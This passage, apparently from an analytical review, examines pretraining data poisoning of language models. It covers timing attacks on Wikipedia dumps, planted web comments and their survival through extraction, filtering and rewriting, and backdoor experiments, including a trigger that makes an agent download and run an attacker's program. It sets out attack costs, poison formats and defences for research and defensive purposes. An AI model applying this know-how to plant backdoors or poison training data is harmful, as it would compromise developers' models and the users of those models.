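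It is also easy to misread. They write that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but 6.5% is really the chance that a single edit gets into the dump. To alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, someone would have to vandalise every article in about a day, and the limits and bans would stop them long before that. Carlini and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to reach such a share. But these measures would do much less to stop someone who wanted to change only ten articles. If the ten edits succeed or fail independently:

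1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

So this attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one edit into the dump, and could raise that chance by redoing any of its edits that volunteers revert.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them, an edit had a better chance than in English. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Some of the low results are misleading. In Slovak and Slovenian, for example, edits are so infrequent that the log gives only a wide range for each copying time, and the formula produces a lower result because of that uncertainty, even though it doesn't protect the dataset. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

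Carlini and colleagues estimated that 90% of reversions come within a day, but newer data suggest that many take far longer. A Wikimedia engineer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted edits across all of the foundation's wikis. Only 55% of the reversions came within 48 hours, and 13% came after more than a year. The two counts measure different things, though. The engineer's includes dictionaries, routine changes by automated accounts and every year since the wikis began. Carlini and colleagues searched for typical comment words, which mostly finds quick, tool-assisted clean-up. Neither count isolates the deliberate falsehoods an attacker would plant.

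### How much of the training data is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Its share of recent corpora is far smaller. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The share is higher in Olmo 3's final training mix, which left out much of the web text.

Even an impossibly thorough attacker who made one badly behaved edit to every article, with a 6.5% chance each time, would reach only a tiny fraction of Dolma 3's documents:

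0.065 × 0.067% ≈ 0.0044%

The share of poisoned tokens would probably be smaller still, because an edit rarely replaces a whole article.

Graf and colleagues argue that Wikipedia makes up too small a share of training data for attacks on it to show much about poisoning web-scale corpora, so they study comment sections instead. This criticism is fair if the attacker needs to reach a large part of the data, but it matters less if a few hundred documents are enough, as experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest for some backdoors. At a success rate of 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 altered articles into a dump. The 6.5% estimate leaves out rate limits and bans, which would matter a great deal at that scale. The altered articles would also have to get through the developer's curation, which the study did not test.

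### Changing when and how Wikipedia makes its dumps

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole day. They calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles if editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikimedia could also hold the finished copy back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, a one-day wait would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, cutting the vandalism in the copy by a factor of five.

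Delaying a Wikipedia dump by a day barely inconveniences its users, whereas strict hash checks would make CC3M's users lose most of their images. But the delay only removes errors that somebody notices. An attacker could pick a neglected article or a language with few editors, or write something false but plausible. Neither defence transfers easily to Common Crawl, because no trusted editors review the web as a whole and honest pages change all the time.

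Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 the foundation stopped making the mid-month dump and began publishing a new kind of export, but apparently not because of this weakness. The engineers' task record, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), gives greater stability as the reason to prefer the new files and doesn't mention poisoning.

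The change still affects the attack. Attackers now have one dump a month to target instead of two. The new exports of current articles also come from a table of the latest versions that Wikimedia updates daily, rather than from a program that visits each article in turn, as its engineers describe in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An article's number should therefore no longer determine when its text is captured, so the 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to these exports.

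The new exports may still be vulnerable. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, they still start on the 1st of each month, and the engineers don't describe a random order or a waiting period for corrections. The old system still produces one widely used file, which contains the current text of the articles. The 2022 analysis may still apply to that file, but no updated estimate seems to exist for either system.

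Some developers may not use these dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers its own snapshots and a live stream of every change. A developer who follows the stream receives corrections as well as false edits, so false edits are removed from the developer's copy once someone reverts them. The copy would still contain any that nobody had reverted by the time the developer froze it for training, but an outsider normally couldn't know when that was.

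## Posting on other people's web pages: comments, advertisements and data filtering

Many sites besides Wikipedia let strangers add text. Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get text into a pretraining corpus through ordinary web pages, mainly by posting comments. Their attacker can only post on public pages, automate the posting, and download the filtering tools that some developers publish, all of which any web user can do. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to anyone's dataset, training code or weights.

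The researchers named their three-stage calculation of the inclusion probability HalfLife. Written out, with the vertical bar meaning "given that", it is:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

### From a comment box to a training corpus

To estimate the first term, they searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.

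For the second term, they replaced real comments in their own copies of these pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran Resiliparse, the program that Olmo 3's developers used to extract readable text from web pages. The output still contained the planted comment in 71.9% of cases.

For the third, they passed the extracted pages through Olmo 3's published filters. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of them, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of what remained, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% survived all three. Multiplying the stages gives the inclusion probability:

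0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured stages multiply to 0.13%.

Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. There are two ways to count the work:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages sampled from the crawl

250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments successfully placed

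An attacker who tried pages at random would have to go through 190,000, while one who already had a list of pages that accept comments would need only 6,300. The first figure is about thirty times larger because 96.6% of the sampled pages have no comments. The second is the better guide to the effort involved, since software can check for a comment box very easily. Graf and colleagues count pages, and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

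Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. If 3.4% of them carry comments, that is roughly 73 million pages.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. These percentages have different denominators. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of what is left at the end. Ettinger and colleagues report that the rule-based and English filters together kept 15.1% of crawled documents. If somebody had planted a comment on every page that has comments, the share of poisoned documents after those two filters would be roughly:

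(0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404) ÷ 0.151 ≈ 1.9%

Comments could therefore reach more of the corpus than the comparison suggests. But this attacker would have to post on tens of millions of pages for each monthly crawl, which is very implausible.

### Would the site publish the comment?

The 3.4% is the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers counted pages that show comments as pages where an attacker could post one, but they acknowledge that a site may have protection against automated posting that doesn't show in the page's code.

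The paper's appendix suggests that the difference is large. Of the 372,883 pages with comments it lists, only 84,429 (23%) accept posts without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to go through about 820,000 pages. But it may not apply. The main sample contained only about 6,200 pages with comments, so the appendix must describe a much larger sample, and the paper doesn't explain how the two are related. An attacker can also register accounts, though this takes more work per site.

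The researchers tested posting on copies of WordPress that they ran themselves. WordPress is the software behind 85.2% of the comment pages they found, and all three of their automated methods could post to it without logging in. This shows that WordPress accepts such comments by default, but not what happens on a site with an owner.

According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software runs several tests on each new comment and puts any that fail into a queue for the owner to approve or delete. Owners can also choose to hold every comment. By default, new Edublogs sites hold all comments from anyone who hasn't had one approved before, according to Edublogs' *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings*. Comments visible in a crawled page have already passed whatever checks the site has, so counting them doesn't measure how many others the site rejected.

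The figure of 6,300 counts only comments that appear, so the attacker would have to submit more if sites rejected some. If sites published one in ten (an invented rate), the attacker would need 63,000 submissions. The real rate is unknown, and it would probably drop during a campaign as spam filters began to recognise the comments.

A new comment can enter the crawl only if the crawler returns to the page while the comment is still there. Every page in the sample was already in the crawl, along with its comments. The study didn't measure how likely a new comment is to be captured, and the three-stage formula has no separate term for this.

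### One extractor and one set of filters

The 71.9% figure depends on Resiliparse, which keeps more of a page than most of its rivals. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of programs that extract text from web pages, found that Resiliparse kept 22.8% of unwanted passages, such as menus and similar clutter, two to three times as many as other leading programs. A stricter program may well remove more comments.

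Some developers remove comments on purpose. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of text from German academic websites, used a different extractor, Trafilatura, with its comment option switched off. For such a corpus, the second term of the formula should be close to zero wherever Trafilatura recognises the comment section.

The extractor also affects which pages get through the later filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same crawled pages and then applied the same filters to each set of results. Of the pages that survived filtering, 61% did so with only one of the three extractors. A page that carries a planted comment into one developer's corpus could therefore easily be missing from another's, even if both started from the same crawl.

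Different filters produce even larger differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that website owners use to feed bad text to AI crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates fluent technical writing and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers rebuilt the curation pipelines of three public datasets and measured how much of its text would survive, alongside a sample of ordinary crawled pages:

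| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text | Ordinary crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |

These figures are for whole pages that the tool generated, so they can't simply replace the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. But they show that an estimate from one pipeline may be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another. Formatting alone can make that much difference. When Zhang and colleagues changed only page features such as punctuation and paragraph length in a different kind of generated text, the share that passed FineWeb's filters ranged from zero to 91.9%.

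The researchers also checked a rebuilt version of FineWeb's filters against the real dataset. The rebuilt filters kept 3.0% of the archived pages from Nepenthes, one of these tools, which generates a maze of nonsense pages. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb contained 36 Nepenthes pages, so about one should have survived, and the researchers found exactly one in the real dataset. One page is weak evidence, but the comment estimate has not been checked against a finished dataset.

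None of these pipelines checks whether a page is true. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the samples of Poison Fountain's code they inspected by hand, yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters used for the StarCoder2 code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters look at things like file structure and syntax, so they miss errors in code with good syntax.

Planted comments also benefit because the filters score the page as a whole, and a 37-word comment is a small part of it. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages survived filtering with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, and concluded that the planted text had no significant effect. That seems to understate the difference a little, since about a quarter fewer pages got through. They also had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments using feedback from the filters, but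 survival didn't noticeably improve, so the choice of page probably matters more than the wording.

Deduplication could be a bigger obstacle than the study suggests. The researchers removed duplicate documents, but this made no difference because two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. Olmo 3's developers also removed passages that recur across documents, a step the study doesn't report testing. That step would be more likely to remove a text pasted unchanged onto thousands of pages than one the attacker varied.

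### Are 250 comments as good as 250 documents?

The calculation above takes its target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose attack was rather different. Their documents totalled 420,000 tokens, and each contained a trigger followed by gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long, so 250 comments total only 12,500 tokens, and each sits inside someone else's article.

The comments therefore contain about 3% as much poisoned text. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs 8,400 comments in the finished corpus and must get about 210,000 published. If it depends on the number of separate examples, 250 might still be enough. Neither study tested which of these matters, so 6,300 is best read as the number of comments that must be published to get 250 into a corpus, not the number needed for a working backdoor.

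The two studies also used different kinds of poison. The 5.5% survival rate was measured on fluent questions and answers, which look much more like ordinary comments than gibberish does.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters and added one of four kinds of poison, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

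| Type of poison | What they looked for afterwards | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company's product is better than another's | The claim | 65.3% |

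Rewriting text works well against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, because a paraphrase need not preserve that string. Removing a backdoor's trigger disables the backdoor, though the harmful text that came with it may still do some damage. Rewriting is less effective against a plain false claim, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

The 250-document figure comes from a type of backdoor that relies on gibberish examples. With rewriting, an attacker would need to publish about 525,000 comments to get 250 of them through, compared with roughly 9,600 for 250 false claims. Both numbers assume that the developer rewrites every page and throws away the originals. A developer who trains on both versions gets little of this protection.

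### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder. Advertisements load when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them. Advertising might otherwise be an even easier route, since anyone can pay an advertising network to put their text on thousands of sites without the owners approving each advertisement.

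Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was all either topic suggestions that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show or stray program code.

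The second term of the formula is therefore about zero for this route, however many slots the attacker buys. Outsiders' ability to put text on web pages is not enough to make these advertisements a serious threat. This result applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically, because the study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher puts in the page itself. A crawler could collect those like any other text, but the attacker would have to deal with each publisher, which makes it hard to do on a large scale.

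### What the planted text did to small models

Getting text into a corpus helps the attacker only if the text changes the model. In an entirely simulated part of their study, Graf and colleagues tested whether it would, using a design from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). The poison consists of text favoring one of two rivals: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair of rivals, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

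The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at three poison rates, then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice. An unaffected model should score about 50%.

The shifts below are for the largest model, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the rates can be converted into numbers of 50-token comments.

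| Poison rate, by tokens | Equivalent number of comments | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 10,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Poisoning clearly affects the pretrained model even at the lowest rate, but fine-tuning removes most of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, and a hundred times more poison made no obvious difference to the remaining shift. With 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, shifts of two or three points could be due to a handful of answers.

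Larger models also lost more of the effect. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift at the 0.1% rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so they can't show whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. Still, the trend doesn't favour the attacker, and commercial models go through far more post-training than these did.

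The effect also depended on the format of the poison. The results in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out and which would look odd under a news article. The researchers also tried the format that looks most like a real comment, a question followed by an answer with no labels. It shifted the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the labelled version, but the effect disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points). A version marked only with "Q" and "A" still produced a shift of 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

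The attacker would also have to publish many comments. Even the lowest rate corresponds to about 10,000 comments in a training set of 52 billion tokens, and at the survival rates measured earlier, about 260,000 would have to be published for that many to remain. To reach the same rate in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, which used 5.9 trillion tokens, an attacker would have to publish about 30 million. This assumes that the number of comments must grow in proportion to the training set, which apparently isn't true for some backdoors.

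The study gives good evidence that comments can get into a pretraining corpus, but much weaker evidence that they would change a finished assistant's answers.

### Removing comments, checking sources and comparing snapshots

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but didn't test any of them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, which treats visitors' posts differently from what the site publishes. A developer could drop comments altogether or filter them more strictly.

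Existing software can already leave out comment sections. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a documented setting that controls whether they count as main content, and Trafilatura has a similar one. However, dropping comments also removes real discussion, which some developers want. The people who labelled pages for *SWEb* (2024), a collection of Scandinavian web text, were told to include comment sections. Dropping comments also doesn't remove forum posts, because they are the main content of their pages.

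Another proposal is provenance-aware filtering, which would flag pages that accept posts without an account, or give them less weight in training. Going by the appendix figures, that would cover about a quarter of the pages with comments. Zhang and colleagues suggest using provenance differently, by looking for sites that people have publicly announced as sources of bad text. All three sites whose output they traced to Common Crawl in their main count had been mentioned on Reddit. This method takes little work and doesn't require judging the text itself, but someone quietly posting comments on other people's blogs wouldn't announce it.

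Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. That requires keeping the older versions, which many pipelines discard as near-duplicates. *RefinedGAW* keeps them, with dates and links between different texts from the same address, although the aim was to study how pages change over time. But honest discussions also gain new comments, so a new comment is weak evidence of manipulation unless similar ones appear on many unrelated sites at once.

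Website owners can act earlier, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or approving first-time commenters by hand. These measures lower the first term of the formula for every developer who uses the crawl, whatever extractor or filters they use. Many of the pages run on WordPress, so a stricter default there would cover a large share of them. Owners already have a reason to want one, because their readers see the spam.

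## How much poisoned text pretraining needs, and what later training removes

Graf and colleagues found that planted comments barely changed the answers of the small fine-tuned models they trained. Other researchers have found stronger effects, some with far less poisoned text. All of this evidence comes from simulated attacks, so it can show how much poisoned text is enough once it is in the corpus and whether post-training removes the effect, but not whether an outsider could get that much text into the corpus.

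### Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested poisoning on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and safe, first on example answers and then on preference pairs. They tested four attack goals, each on a separate set of models.

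| Attacker's goal | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Make the model repeat its private instructions | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Make the model comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Make the model prefer one product, or believe a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

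The researchers called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so the effect could be small. The measures also differ by row. For leaked instructions, they kept the best of up to ten attempts. For beliefs, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, as Graf and colleagues did later, and didn't count what the model wrote.

Although the attack failed, the trigger still changed how the model responded to harmful requests, often making its answers incoherent. Safety training had apparently not erased the association with the trigger, even though it no longer produced anything useful to an attacker. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, since the models were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full models.

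Only the gibberish attack was also tested at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens. It had no clear effect at 0.0001%, the lowest rate tested.

The paper argues that an attacker could realistically reach 0.1%. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the original OLMo models, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia:

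0.065 × 4.3% ≈ 0.28%

This treats 6.5% as the share of text that one attacker could rewrite, but it is the chance that a given edit succeeds. Newer corpora also rely much less on Wikipedia. An attacker who rewrote all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would change only 0.04% of the tokens, which is still below 0.1%.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues fixed the poison count instead, and let the rate fall as training sets grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. Each combination got 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran everything three times:

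8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers scored it by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had seen a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had read between them.

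At 1,680 tokens per document, the attack needed between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens. That fits fairly well with *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, where the gibberish attack had no clear effect at 100,000 tokens and a clear one at 1 million. That study tested its models after post-training, so it is plausible that a gibberish backdoor needs only several hundred documents of this length to survive post-training. But the two studies used different models and poison formats, and nobody has tested this directly.

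Souly and colleagues didn't post-train any of their 72 models, so the 250-document result describes raw pretrained models, which few people talk to. This is why they don't claim a complete attack.

### Does the count matter more than the rate?

Souly and colleagues also tested the result on another behaviour. They used poisoned data to resume the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They would have preferred to test compliance with harmful requests, but a pretrained model continues harmful text even without a trigger, so that kind of backdoor only becomes visible after safety training.

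Souly and colleagues varied how many poisoned examples went into each batch (the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) and how often a poisoned batch came up. Success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples, though each example had less effect when more of them shared a batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This slightly favours a real attacker, whose documents would be thinly scattered anyway.

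The researchers also added fully poisoned batches to Pythia's pretraining, starting from checkpoints a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end. Four batches were enough no matter how much clean text the model had already trained on. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences. Packing probably inflated this number, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that every backdoor needs the same 250.

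They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which would take the access of a contractor or a dataset publisher. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. They fitted an equation to these runs, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the poison count:

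attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Solving the equation for 80% success gives about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 seen in the experiments, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation. The equation is still useful for showing how slowly the number grows, since a hundred times more data raises it by only about a sixth.

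Other choices by the developer mattered much more. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights. The order of the data mattered too. When they put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 examples worked but 20 didn't. When they also let the learning rate shrink during training, as developers commonly do, the poison had little effect. An outside attacker normally controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the data.

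### Training the backdoor away

Souly and colleagues also kept training poisoned Pythia models on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures in this test and don't claim to know what makes a backdoor last. After one run with five fully poisoned batches, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first, then ever more slowly, so some of the backdoor remained when pretraining ended.

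Clean training could also help the attacker. Right after poisoning, some models switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to find by accident. Further clean training soon stopped these mistaken switches, while the real trigger kept working. A backdoor planted early in pretraining therefore has more time to fade, but what remains of it is harder to notice.

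Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers built a small "simulated alignment" dataset that taught the models to answer German questions in English. Training on 2,000 of these examples cut the attack success rate on Pythia to almost zero, and 100 examples cut it to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo.

This result is encouraging for developers, but the test was easy because the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German and trained directly against German answers. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can only train against behaviours they already worry about. Safety training covers harmful answers, which may be why the backdoor that produced them failed in the 2024 study while those that produced gibberish or leaked instructions persisted.

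### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They also used a fuller training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer terminal.

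One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's employees might type during normal work.

The headline success rate of 92.7% for the company-name trigger is the share of requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The study's appendix gives the success rate for a single attempt. The figures below are averages over three training runs, measured at the end of post-training.

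| Model size | Company name, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Company name, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for the company name. For the rare string it gives a misleading picture, because the attempts are far from independent. If they were independent, a 1.8% chance per attempt would add up to:

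1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor activated fairly often on about a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Repeating a request that doesn't activate it may therefore achieve nothing.

Even 50.9% on a single attempt is alarming for an agent with access to someone's computer. Without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of 300 terminal requests, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models.

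The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the requests also differed. The requests with the company name asked the agent to set something up, which is a natural time to download and run a script. The requests with the rare string were unrelated chores, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. They don't appear to have tried the same set-up requests with a different company's name in the path. So the company name may be a much better trigger, or the agent may just produce the planted command more readily when it suits the task.

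How the researchers wrote the poison made a large difference. One design used transcripts of an assistant carrying out the behaviour, and the other used ordinary-looking technical texts that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the company-name trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% with the factual texts and only 3.2% with the transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a pattern of responses but leaves a belief intact, though they didn't test this explanation. A defence that looks only for planted conversations would miss the factual texts.

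Post-training did not weaken this backdoor overall. The average success rate for the company name in the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on example answers, probably because the model first had to learn to act as an agent. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues survive fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues did not show this, and their small alignment test suggested the opposite.

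### How many documents did the agent attack need?

Hu and colleagues say that their attack needs no privileged access, only that a set of poisoned documents enters a web crawl. But 0.1% is a lot of documents. In a corpus of the same size, 2,500 of their documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens, so the main experiment must have used about:

2,500 × (0.1 ÷ 0.0005) = 500,000 documents

The way they generated the documents leads to the same number, since they combined 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 styles.

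They added these documents directly to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FineWeb's filters, 8.7% of ordinary crawled pages passed. If the planted pages passed at the same rate, the attacker would have to publish about 5.7 million of them and get a crawler to collect them all. This would be a large operation even on the attacker's own websites, and millions of new pages on related subjects might well attract attention.

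The study's abstract stresses that the attack still works to some degree at 0.0005%. These are the results for the largest model with the rare string, from a single training run at each rate:

| Poisoned documents | Poison rate, by tokens | At least 1 of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

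The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 test requests, and the 0.07% is about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The models never produced the command on the same requests without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, though tiny. It was also larger with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The run at 0.1% was the most successful of their three at that rate, so the table's starting figure is higher than their typical result.

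In the appendix, all five runs with 250 poisoned documents had a 0% success rate. Together, these runs covered both triggers and all three model sizes. The company-name trigger also failed with 2,500 documents in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that the paper's most alarming result, the 92.7%, can be achieved with far fewer than half a million documents.

It is also unclear what a developer with a bigger corpus should conclude, because the experiments don't show whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. If it depends on the number, 500,000 documents might be enough for any model. If it depends on the share, poisoning 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would take nearly 30 million documents of the same length.

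Even a successful backdoor has to get past any controls on the agent's actions. Hu and colleagues scored the model's text and did not run the command on anyone's machine. They recommend limiting what an agent may do, requiring a person to approve risky commands, and screening commands before they run. These measures don't depend on finding the trigger, so they look more promising than trying to remove every poisoned document from the corpus.

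### Poison that never contains the planted behaviour

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show in *Winter Soldier* that a developer can search the corpus for the text a suspected backdoor produces and find nothing. They taught models a secret reply to a secret prompt without putting that pair in the training set. Their aim was to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data.

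The method starts from a model that the researchers have already trained themselves. They calculate how its weights would have to change to make the secret reply more likely after the secret prompt. They then search for other text that would push the weights in nearly the same direction during training. The search maximises the cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

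cos(change from learning the secret, change from learning the poison)

The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. To check for the secret, they gave a model the secret prompt and looked at whether each token of the reply was among its 20 most likely next tokens. For a random token from the vocabulary of 49,136, this would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time:

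20 ÷ 49,136 ≈ 0.0004

A few hits are therefore enough to rule out coincidence. For the largest model, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, which is very strong evidence that the model had learned from the poison. Hits don't measure how often the attack succeeds, though, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it.

The attacker must also know the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the general design of the model, and must be able to train a similar model first. Poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but the researchers didn't test it with a different tokenizer. The poison reads like a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every sample as low quality.

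Souly and colleagues cite this work as a reason defenders can't rely on data filtering alone. It shows that searching the data for the planted behaviour isn't enough, but ordinary quality filtering would stop the attack in its current form. Bouaziz and colleagues leave the effect of post-training to future work.

### False medical claims

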